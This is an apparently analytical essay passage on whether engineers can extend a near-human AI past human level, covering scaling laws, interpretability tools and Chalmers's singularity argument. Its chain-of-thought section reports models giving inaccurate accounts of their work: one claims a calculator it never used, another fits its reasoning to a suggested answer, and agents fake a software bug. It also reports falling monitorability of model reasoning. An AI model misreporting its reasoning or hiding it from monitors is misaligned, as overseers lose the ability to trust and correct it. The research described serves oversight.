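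*Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* includes an exchange with Yudkowsky in which Loosemore complained that people who treat the mind as a Bayesian reasoner mistake a formalism that roughly describes a system for the system's mechanism. He compared them to Ptolemaic astronomers, who kept adding epicycles. The loss formula is also only a rough description, with no terms for grammar, memory or reasoning. But Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well enough to be useful for centuries, and the formula is useful to engineers in the same way.

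Loosemore was right that experiment would do more than analysis. At least for prediction, though, he was too pessimistic about extending a design that already works. Developers enlarged the same basic kind of network many times over, and its loss kept falling.

### From loss to abilities

A lower loss means better prediction on average, but it is weak evidence about any particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and a model learns to multiply, raising the probability it assigns to the right answer from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00046, about a seventieth of the drop from quadrupling Chinchilla's compute.

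Abilities can also appear more suddenly than the improvements behind them. If a proof has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes about 11% of proofs. At 95% per step, it completes about 60%. A researcher who counts only finished proofs will see a jump in the completion rate even if accuracy on each step improved gradually.

Chinchilla's own test results were uneven. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that it did better in 51 subjects, the same in two, and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic, despite training on four times as much text as Gopher with the same compute. People also found the overall gain hard to foresee. A group of 73 forecasters had predicted a best score of 63.4% for June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

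Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small changes to an experiment could change the pattern. For example, performance on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that presented the test differently. The researchers added that better measurement might overcome some of these difficulties.

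Later work suggests that a model's accuracy on particular tasks can be predicted. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of publicly available models to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula, and it also worked on kinds of model that weren't in its training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple trend when developers keep conditions constant. But it also notes that models trained with similar amounts of compute can perform very differently because of the training they receive after pretraining.

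These methods extrapolate from existing tests and from models that people have already measured, so they help little with an ability that nobody has thought to test. One of the better ways to predict what an opaque network will do is to train a second network, which is also opaque.

### Mechanism, recipe and behaviour

Suppose a language model is bad at multiplying long numbers. Its engineers might know the mechanism, meaning how the weights perform the calculation, including where the network stores each digit and at which layer it loses the carry. They might instead know about the training recipe, for example that ten million more worked examples will halve the error. Or they might know about the model's behaviour, having found in tests that it gets nearly all four-digit products right but most eight-digit ones wrong.

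The engineers who build today's models know a good deal about training recipes. The loss formula is a precise, though flawed, part of that knowledge. They also know a lot about how the models behave, but only on the tasks they test. They know only the fragments of the mechanism that researchers have recovered by inspecting trained networks.

Premise 1 requires knowledge of the mechanism, so it is largely false of the systems that have made the most progress. Voss's imagined designer could trace a wrong turn in the maze to one faulty rule, but an engineer at an AI laboratory is more likely to see a poor score, change the training data and check whether the score improves.

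The conclusion can still hold with this weaker knowledge, as the farmers' success with wheat and cattle suggests. Engineers may also understand a single fault well without a general theory. James Watt noticed that Thomas Newcomen's steam engine wasted much of its steam reheating the cylinder at every stroke, and he fixed this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. He made this large improvement decades before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of heat engines in 1824.

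Understanding the mechanism becomes more valuable as trials become more expensive. Hoffmann's team could train 400 models because most were small, but nobody can afford 400 attempts at the largest model. Developers therefore experiment on small models and extrapolate to larger ones, a method that predicts loss better than it predicts abilities.

Nobody knows which fixes would take a near-human prototype past human level, so premise 5 has to rest instead on engineers' record of improving systems through trial and error, scaling and measurement.

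### The case for a theory

Some researchers doubt that this will be enough. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, published a short reply to Kurzweil in 2002 (Sawyer and McCarthy 2002, in *Ray Kurzweil*). He accepted that human-level AI would come but wrote that it required "fundamental conceptual advances". He thought this might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take 500. He didn't say what would count as such an advance. Training a network to predict text on an enormous scale might qualify, but it improved how machines learn without giving people a better account of what thinking is.

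Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn an internal model of the physical world, largely from video, and use it to predict the results of their actions and plan. If he is right, premise 3 fails for language models, but that would not show that engineers need to understand the mechanism. The machines LeCun proposes would also be large trained networks, and their weights might be just as hard to interpret.

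Lourie and colleagues ask for a more modest theory, one that would explain why some abilities improve predictably with scale and others don't. When a model fails at a task and larger models fail just as badly, engineers could use such a theory to determine whether the method is missing something necessary or the models are still too small. Test scores alone can't settle this, because some of the 46 tasks showed almost no progress until performance suddenly rose.

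Engineers without a theory can still try both remedies, by training a larger model and by experimenting with changes to the method. The experiments are affordable if there are only a few plausible changes and small models are enough to test them. If there are thousands of plausible changes, and the right one makes a difference only in the largest models, the engineers are in the trap that Loosemore described, and spending more on the same experiments may not help.

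## What engineers can learn by inspecting a system's thinking

A team could escape Loosemore's trap if it could look inside a failing model and see what was missing. According to premise 2, designers can do this. Voss promised a system that could retrace its own decisions, and the designer in the maze example found the faulty rule by searching a log.

Engineers can record far more about a language model than she could about her explorer. They have every weight, they can save every number the network computes while it answers a question, and they can rerun the network with any of those numbers changed. Goertzel had hoped for this kind of access to an emulated brain. Yet Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who studied a model built by their own company, Anthropic, begin *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by admitting that the mechanisms behind such models' abilities are mostly unknown.

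### Why the numbers are hard to read

A network's neurons produce intermediate numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret because most neurons respond to many unrelated things rather than to a single concept. Researchers think this happens partly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern spread over many neurons. This arrangement is called superposition.

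Suppose a layer has only two numbers to represent three concepts. "Dog" is the pattern (1, 0), "river" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" is (−0.5, −0.87). A sentence about a dog in a river produces the sum of the first two patterns, (0.5, 0.87). Neither number means anything alone, but someone with a list of the patterns can work out which concepts are present. If all three concepts were active, the patterns would cancel to zero, so the scheme works only when few are active at once.

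A layer in a real network has thousands of numbers and no accompanying list of the patterns in them. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, first have to identify those patterns.

### From patterns to causes

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, with a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had developed on an 18-layer network. It has five steps:

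1. Train a second network to imitate the model's neurons using a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at any time. Each feature is a candidate for one entry in the missing list. Lindsey's team used 30 million.
2. Label the features by reading passages of text that activate them. One might respond to mentions of Texas, another to requests for a capital city.
3. Take a single prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature pushes the others and the final answer. The result is an attribution graph. It includes error terms for everything the second network failed to imitate, and nobody can interpret those.
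4. Remove the weak links and group similar features by hand.
5. Return to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

For example, the model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

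The last step matters because a plausible label proves little. A common way to score a feature is to have a program describe it, then test how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, often score about as well as features from trained networks.

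### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's correct answer to an addition problem, 95, back along two parallel paths. On one path, features that respond to the numbers' rough size produce a sum near 92. On the other, features that respond to the final digits, 6 and 9, look up the fact that the sum must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same two paths as before. According to the researchers, the model learned to add by adjusting its weights until it predicted sums correctly, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written. Nothing in that process makes the model's explanation match the way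 it adds.

This could easily mislead an engineer. Suppose the model had answered 85. A child who forgot to carry the 1 would get the same answer, so an engineer who believed the model's account would give it more practice at carrying. The real fault would be a rough estimate that came out too low. The extra practice might still fix it, because any additional sums would help the model learn to estimate, but the engineer would be wrong about why the model had improved.

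Engineers who adjusted a feature directly to correct a model's sums would risk changing the dates it gives in references. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in references to academic journals. In one reference, the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model wrote 1998.

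Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their graphs also treat the model's attention, which moves information from one word to another, as given, so they can show which words the model used but not why it attended to them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much like adding hours by turning the hand of a clock. This may be another description of what Claude does, or the models may work differently. Researchers still have no single account of how language models do two-digit addition, and the near-human prototype's engineers would have to explain failures in far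 harder tasks.

### The words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a method that takes less compute because it doesn't require training millions of features. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they looked for the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say it, immediately or later.

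To find these patterns, they measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the activations at the final layer, for the current word and all later ones. They averaged the effects over a thousand prompts, because a single prompt would mix the model's general tendencies with peculiarities of that text. The result is one matrix for each layer, which they used to convert that layer's activations into a ranked list of words:

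J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

reading = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

- h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer.
- J is the averaged matrix. Mathematicians call a matrix of this kind a Jacobian, so the researchers named the method the Jacobian lens.
- norm rescales the numbers, as the model itself does before choosing a word.
- W is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each word.
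- softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the readings from the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, the model's answer matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readings showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers. This is quite close to the retraceable decision that Voss wanted.

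The researchers' main finding is that the model uses these patterns to reason as well as to choose its words. When they suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each position, across enough layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but it could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. They compare the patterns to the "global workspace" of a neuroscience theory, which holds that at any moment a few pieces of information in the brain are available to all its other processes.

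But most of the model's activity lies outside this workspace. The patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. In one test, the model continued a passage with line breaks in roughly the right places, which required tracking the number of characters in each line. No numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, the model said 46, numbers appeared in the readings, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. If the model had broken lines in the wrong place, an engineer looking for the cause would have seen nothing relevant in the readings, even though the model was using the count.

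The method also shows only concepts that have their own entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some readings made no sense to the researchers, and those from the first third of the layers were mostly noise. *J-Space*, a walk-through on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but the figures above come from Anthropic's study of its own models.

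### Reading the chain of thought

A much easier way to inspect a language model is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. A person can read it without special tools, and developers can search millions of pages of it automatically.

The text is likely to be informative. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they suppressed the workspace patterns, the model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly.

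But the model has learned to write this text, and it can misrepresent the computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared attribution graphs with the chain of thought in three cases. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the square root of 64, as it claimed. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation in the graph. In the third case, they gave it the same cosine but said that someone had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 in the next step, so it worked backward, dividing 4 by 5 and reporting the cosine as 0.8.

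Researchers checked this by changing the suggested answers. On the cosine problem, the model reached whichever answer they suggested, but on the square root it gave the correct answer regardless. The experiments show that a chain of thought can be faithful on one problem and invented on another, but three cases are too few to estimate how often each happens.

OpenAI has measured a related property, "monitorability", on a larger scale. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines this as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. In September 2026 the company reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for Astra compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, Astra also scored significantly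 lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

OpenAI added that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, and that preserving monitorability remains a core goal of its research. The measurement concerns how well the chain of thought reveals misconduct, not how faithful it is in general. A chain of thought could reveal every act of misbehaviour and still misdescribe how the model adds numbers, and an engineer looking for the cause of a wrong answer needs different information from a monitor looking for misconduct. Still, it would be surprising if the text had become much less informative only about misconduct.

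The trend may continue because of how models are designed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. A looped model can do more of its reasoning without text. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

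Astra is a stronger model than Sol, but OpenAI can see less of Astra's reasoning. This is some evidence against the idea that engineers must be able to inspect a system's reasoning to improve it.

### Whether inspection has made systems more capable

It is hard to find a published case in which engineers diagnosed a problem inside a language model and then used the diagnosis to build a more capable model.

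Lindsey and colleagues describe earlier work which found that some models fail two-step questions because they complete the first step too late. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might identify Texas only after the signal has passed the layers that could have supplied the capital, so it can't use what those layers store. The researchers who found this proposed giving earlier layers access to information from later ones. Looping has a similar effect because it sends the results of later layers back through earlier ones, but that similarity isn't evidence that the diagnosis led OpenAI to adopt looping. If developers did use looping to fix this problem, they would also make the chain of thought less useful for finding the next fault.

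Lindsey and colleagues diagnosed another failure themselves. When they asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named one he hadn't written. They found that the model declines such questions by default unless features for familiar names and known answers block the refusal. It recognised Karpathy's name, so it answered even though it didn't know the answer. When they suppressed those features strongly enough, it declined.

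This suppression is like cutting the link between the red ball and the turn in the maze. It corrects one mistake, but it also sometimes made the model hesitate over which sport Michael Jordan played. A proper repair would train the model to distinguish recognising a name from knowing the answer. Engineers can identify this goal from the graph, but they would still have to find training examples that achieve it.

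Gurnee and colleagues turned a finding into a new training method. If a model reasons with patterns for words it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves when uninterrupted. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through each of ten thousand tasks and asked it to reflect on what it was doing. They then trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles to the task.

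The researchers tested the method on 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one. The trained model gave more honest reports without being asked to reflect, and its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22, which is good evidence about why the method worked. This is the clearest case here of inspection leading to a better model, but the test measured only honesty, not whether the model had become better at finding real bugs. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's claim, which Gizmodo reported, that monitoring chains of thought has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

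Sophisticated tools have also struggled to beat simple ones. The best-known way of extracting features is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a model's activations from a long list of features while using only a few at a time. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used these features to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. The features did worse than a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples of what the researcher wants to detect. The team decided to make fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

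*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. Adding the features to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results. The features looked promising for finding faulty datasets, which would be useful to engineers, but the researchers later got similar results without them. The paper cites successes elsewhere, including the removal of bias from a classifier, but each concerned a single example, and some lacked careful comparisons with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that most studies measure how accurately the features reproduce a model's activations rather than whether they help with a useful task.

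A linear probe also inspects the inside of a model, so these results don't count against inspection in general. They suggest that engineers who already know what they are looking for can use a detector that takes little compute. Features should be more useful to someone who doesn't know what is wrong, but that is harder to test.

There is little evidence that inspection has made language models more capable. But AI companies don't publish much about how they train their best models, so there may be good cases that outsiders haven't heard about. Engineers probably learn a lot from reading chains of thought. For instance, they might notice that a model keeps misreading dates, add training examples with dates in several formats, and check whether the errors become rarer.

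Inspecting a system's thinking is likely to take more researcher time than that routine of measuring failures, changing the data or the training, and measuring again. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that when their method works, a trained researcher usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, before any follow-up experiments. If a quarter of attempts succeed, a researcher who investigated a hundred failures would explain about 25 of them, and those alone would take 25 to 50 hours. A benchmark can score thousands of answers automatically and then measure whether a repair worked.

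The slower method can still reveal things that a score would not. In one example, Lindsey and colleagues found that before Claude wrote the first word of a rhyming couplet's second line, it was already considering "rabbit" and "habit" as endings, and the planned ending influenced the words that led up to it. They had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and then pick a rhyme. A team that wanted better verse would now know to work on how the model chooses its rhymes at the start of the line. It would still have to find training data that improved the choice, and then ask readers whether the poems were better.

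## Whether each system can serve as the basis for a better one

Finding and repairing one fault improves the system once. Premise 3, that the method extends to better systems, requires each repaired version to be a usable starting point for the next improvement, until the system is well above the best humans.

### The charge of circularity

McDermott thought the usual account of how machines will overtake us is circular. In that account, a machine becomes superhuman by redesigning itself, but he argued that it would already have to be superhuman to design a superhuman mind.

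It is fair to object to any account in which a human-level machine redesigns itself into a superhuman one in a single step, because the machine has roughly the same abilities as the people who built it, and their best efforts produced only a human-level machine.

The charge of circularity doesn't seem to apply to improvement by human designers, because their ability doesn't depend on the machine's. A different objection is that building a superhuman mind may take superhuman ability, whoever does the building. This is a claim about how hard the work is, and it needs evidence. People can certainly make some things that outdo them. Toolmakers shaped early machine tools by hand, used them to make more accurate parts for later ones, and eventually reached a precision far beyond what anyone could achieve by hand. People designed every generation of these tools. It helped that precision is easy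 to measure, but even so, they will never machine a part to a tolerance of zero.

### A chain of slightly better minds

In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, Goertzel answered McDermott with a chain of small steps. If a mind M1 can design a slightly better mind, M2, then M2 can design a slightly better M3, and so on. Each machine does only work within its own ability, so there is no circularity. Each needs to know only enough about minds like itself to improve on one, which doesn't require a universal theory of intelligence. As Shanahan (2011) points out, a successor can also be the same machine after it has modified itself.

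People could instead do the designing at every step. M2 would then only have to be a better starting point than M1, not a better designer. This requirement is easier to meet, because a machine might become excellent at medicine and remain useless at designing machines. The drawback is that human designers, unlike the machines in Goertzel's chain, would not get cleverer with each step, while the work may get harder.

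Either way, "slightly better" doesn't specify how much the improvements add up to. Suppose a competent adult scores 100 on some measure of general ability and the prototype scores 90. The table follows two projects that both gain 10 points from their first improvement. In the first project, each gain is half the previous one (10, 5, 2.5 and so on), while in the second the gains are 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on.

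| Version | Gains that halve | Gains of 10, 10/2, 10/3 … |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 90 | 90 |
| First successor | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 105 | 105 |
| Third | 107.5 | 108.3 |
| Fourth | 108.8 | 110.8 |
| Fifth | 109.4 | 112.8 |
| Limit | 110 | none |

The halving project never passes 110, however many successors it builds. The other project eventually passes any score, but it needs 227 successors to reach 150 and 12,367 to reach 190. At one successor a year, reaching 150 would take 227 years, so having no limit would be little help to the designers. A chain with a limit can also be good enough. If the halving project's first gain were 40 points and later gains still halved, its limit would be 170, and it would reach 150 in two steps. The engineers should therefore care more about how far their chain gets in the number of steps they can complete than about whether it has a limit.

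Whether intelligence appears to keep growing from one system to the next depends partly on how it is measured. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, concedes that if an argument for ever-growing intelligence succeeds on one measure, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. For example, if successive versions of a model score 90%, 95% and 97.5% on a benchmark, the gains are shrinking and the score can never pass 100%. But each new version halves the errors, so on a scale that counts halvings, progress is steady. When scores flatten, engineers need harder problems to tell whether the model has stopped improving or is just near the test's maximum score.

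### Two programs that ran out of steam

Critics of self-improving machines could point to programs that had stalled. They most often mentioned Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, according to Hall, who found this ironic because those two had come closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

AM, which appeared in 1976, made discoveries in mathematics. Lenat gave it some elementary ideas about sets and many heuristics, which are rules of thumb for picking promising topics, running experiments and judging whether a result is interesting. AM added its discoveries to its stock of concepts and explored them too. Haase recalls in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM made super-intelligent machines seem close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared.

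AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and found new concepts by making small changes to old ones. One program checked whether two lists were identical by comparing them item by item. Removing the instruction that compares the items leaves a program that checks only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. AM could find ideas like this because basic mathematical concepts can be written as very short Lisp programs, so a small change to one often produces another.

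Lenat first thought that AM lacked the right heuristics. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, it could open up new fields but couldn't discover powerful rules for exploring them. The remedy seemed to be to let AM study heuristics as one more field, but each heuristic was a large block of Lisp code, and small changes to it usually produced nonsense. So Lenat designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of small labelled slots, where small changes usually made sense. Eurisko, the program that used this language, worked in eight areas, including the design of naval fleets, before it stalled too. Haase concluded that a discovery program needs a close fit between how it writes down its concepts and what they mean. AM had that fit for elementary mathematics by luck, but people had to engineer it for other fields.

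AM's failure is evidence against machines that improve themselves, but it is more interesting as evidence about engineers. Lenat had written the program, could read every line, and traced its trouble to a cause before rebuilding it, so he had nearly everything premises 1 and 2 require. Even so, his first diagnosis missed the importance of the representation. His redesign, Eurisko, was more versatile, so he was able to extend the method once. Progress then stopped well short of general intelligence, although Lenat understood Eurisko at least as well as he had understood AM.

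Hall reports a general explanation for such failures. Every learning system has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some hypotheses over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, while a weak one makes it general but too slow for all but small problems. AM's preference for short Lisp programs fits this explanation, since it worked well for arithmetic and poorly for nearly everything else. Even if, as critics concluded, any usable learner must be limited in what it can learn, that limit could be well above human level, and engineers can replace a bias that has stopped being useful.

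### Chimpanzees and scientists

Some of the critics' evidence came from animals. Many species learn, and some teach, as cats do when they house-train their kittens. But chimpanzees will never build an artificial mind as good as their own, no matter how long they work on it, because the concepts they can form are limited. Hall saw that the same could be true of people. If we can't form the concepts needed to design a mind better than our own, premise 5 fails and human engineers will never turn a near-human prototype into a superhuman intelligence.

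Hall's best answer was the scientific community. It is free of the limits of a single scientist, who learns slowly, forgets much, ages and dies. It can also abandon a framework that its members find obvious, as when people stopped believing that the ground stands still. Hall saw no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. Anyone who can build a human-level machine can build a community of them, so he concluded that human-level intelligence, suitably organised, is enough for open-ended improvement.

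A few centuries of successful science are good evidence that science can achieve more than any one person could, though they can't show that it has no limit. The argument supports the engineering claim better than the one Hall was defending, because the community of human scientists already exists and would be working on the prototype. Its weakness is that it applies only "in the long run", since science may have no upper bound and still take three hundred years to solve a particular problem.

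Hall also drew on evolution, which, like AM, searches for improvements and builds on what it finds. Every addition enlarges the number of possibilities to search, so by the critics' reasoning evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Because it didn't, Hall inferred that something keeps the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and he thought programmers could probably adapt it. This is decent evidence that a method of improvement can be extended very far. But evolution had billions of years, and Hall admitted that this organising principle was one of the missing pieces.

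Hall did not expect a single human-level machine to take off by itself. Someone would first have to improve such machines to the level of research scientists, and there would have to be a community of them. He didn't say who would do this, but machines that are not yet good enough to improve themselves would presumably need human engineers. So Hall's case for self-improvement depends on ordinary engineering to raise machines from the level of an average person to that of a scientist. He thought it would be slow, partly because he expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. He was wrong about programming, at least, since language models were writing useful code while they were still weak at much else.

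### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI+

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers turned the step past human level into an explicit argument. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The step from AI to AI+ goes like this:

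- **Extendible method.** If there is AI, it will come from an extendible method, meaning one that "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems".
- **Capacity to extend.** If AI comes from an extendible method, we will soon afterwards have the capacity to extend that method.
- **Result.** Extending the method that produced AI will yield AI+.
- **Conclusion.** Absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+.

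"Soon afterwards" means within decades. The "we" who extend the method are people, so up to AI+ Chalmers's argument is a more carefully worded version of the claim that engineers could improve the prototype. He needs machines that design better machines only for the further step to AI++.

Chalmers says the definition of "extendible" makes the second and third claims true immediately, which leaves only the first to argue about. The capacity to extend the method does follow, but only because the definition contains the word "easily". The difficulty of the engineering therefore counts against the first claim, that AI will come from an extendible method.

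An extendible method need not lead to AI+. A method that produced a machine slightly more intelligent than the average person would be extendible, but AI+ has to be more intelligent than any living human. In the table above, the project whose gains halve starts below a competent adult and ends at 110. If the best human scores 130, that project improves its method repeatedly without reaching AI+. So Chalmers must also assume that the gap between the average person and the most intelligent is small compared with how far the method can be extended. This may well be true, but it depends on how much human intelligence varies and can't be established by definition.

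His evidence for extendible methods is the history of computing, in which a better product soon makes each new one obsolete. If people write the AI directly, they will be able to improve the program in several respects. If they train or evolve it, they can improve the learning or evolutionary algorithm and run it for longer. The point about written programs is weak. Programmers have improved word processors in multiple respects for decades without making them more intelligent. Lenat's improvements to his discovery program did make it more capable, but only up to a point. The point about training is much better, given how far language models improved as developers enlarged them. However, a system that learns purely by imitating people might stop at their level.

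### Methods that may not extend

Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but it has never been a method that people could improve to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers observes that if people have better sex, it doesn't follow that their babies will be geniuses.

Brain emulation is the more serious example. Suppose engineers copy the brain of a competent but unremarkable mathematician. The first copy is crude and makes mistakes the original wouldn't, so it is a near-human prototype. The engineers improve the scan, then the model of each neuron, and the copy improves with every revision. Once the copy is accurate, it performs like the original, and a scan at ten times the resolution will only produce a more faithful copy of the same mathematician.

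An outsider watching that project would have seen steady progress up to human level and no warning that it was about to end. The engineers' target was a human brain, so Premise 4, that nothing special happens at human level, can fail even if minds far better than ours are possible.

Chalmers accepts that emulation will not be enough by itself, but he suggests four ways it could still help. People could run the emulations on faster hardware, run many together, modify them, or study them to learn how brains produce intelligence. His revised claim is that AI will come either from an extendible method or from one that soon leads to an extendible method. The second possibility is less secure than it sounds, because nearly all changes to an emulated brain would do harm, even though making them is as easy as changing a number in a file. Finding the good changes is the research programme that Goertzel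 had described three years earlier, and Chalmers's "soon" is vague enough to allow for it taking either years or decades.

### Capacity and defeaters

The conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, such as people not wanting to build AI+ or governments stopping them.

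The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and criticized it in a piece that IEET published. He complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and took the clause about defeaters to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". In the published paper, Chalmers defines all three terms and says that a defeater is not just anything that would prevent the outcome, since that would make his conclusion almost trivial. If engineers try for a century and can't find any way to improve their AI, they lack the capacity to do so, and his argument is wrong.

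The distinction is less clear when the obstacle is cost. If engineers knew exactly which training run would take their system past the best humans, but it would cost more than the world produces in a year, they could be described as lacking only the money or as lacking the capacity. Chalmers allows in a footnote that resource limits could fall on either side of the distinction, and says this won't matter much for his purposes. It matters a good deal for the engineering claim, because engineers can't do work that nobody can pay for, so such a cost should count against premise 5. A decision to stop should not, because a team that could build the next system and chooses not to hasn't shown that its method fails to extend.

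Of the possible defeaters, Prinz (2013) worried most that human life may end before engineers develop such systems. That would make the forecast wrong, but it wouldn't show whether the method was extendible.

### The symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a symposium of 26 contributions on Chalmers's paper. In his reply, Chalmers (2012) counted about seven of them as wholehearted scepticism and noted that only three of those engaged with his premises in detail.

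McDermott (2012), one of the three, argued in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit, as the halving project does. Chalmers replied that his definition excludes such series. It counts a machine as the next in the series only if its intelligence exceeds its creator's by at least a fixed amount, δ. If δ is 10 points, the halving project's series ends at its first successor, because the second gains only 5.

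The definition is legitimate, but it does not show that there will always be a machine that gains the full δ. To show that, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that the thesis might fail, with gains shrinking from 10% in one generation to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after, and that his whole case may depend on it. He found it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators examined the thesis.

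The engineering claim doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis, because human designers don't rely on the machine becoming a better designer. But they need a method that can be extended, and McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers answered that the step from AI to AI+ requires only "small finite extendibility", and he expected more intelligent systems to find new methods for going further. Chalmers seems right about what the argument requires, as long as the human range is narrow enough for a small extension to cross it.

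McDermott also tried to show from the theory of computation that no method is extendible. For many scheduling and routing problems, nobody knows a program that solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Under McDermott's formal definition, an extendible method would have to produce programs that solve ever larger problems of this sort efficiently. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter he wrote with Anna Salamon, replied that a superhuman program only has to vastly outperform people, who can't solve all the large cases either. McDermott agreed when Muehlhauser sent him the reply. That removes the mathematical objection but leaves the practical one, that nobody had shown any existing method to be extendible enough.

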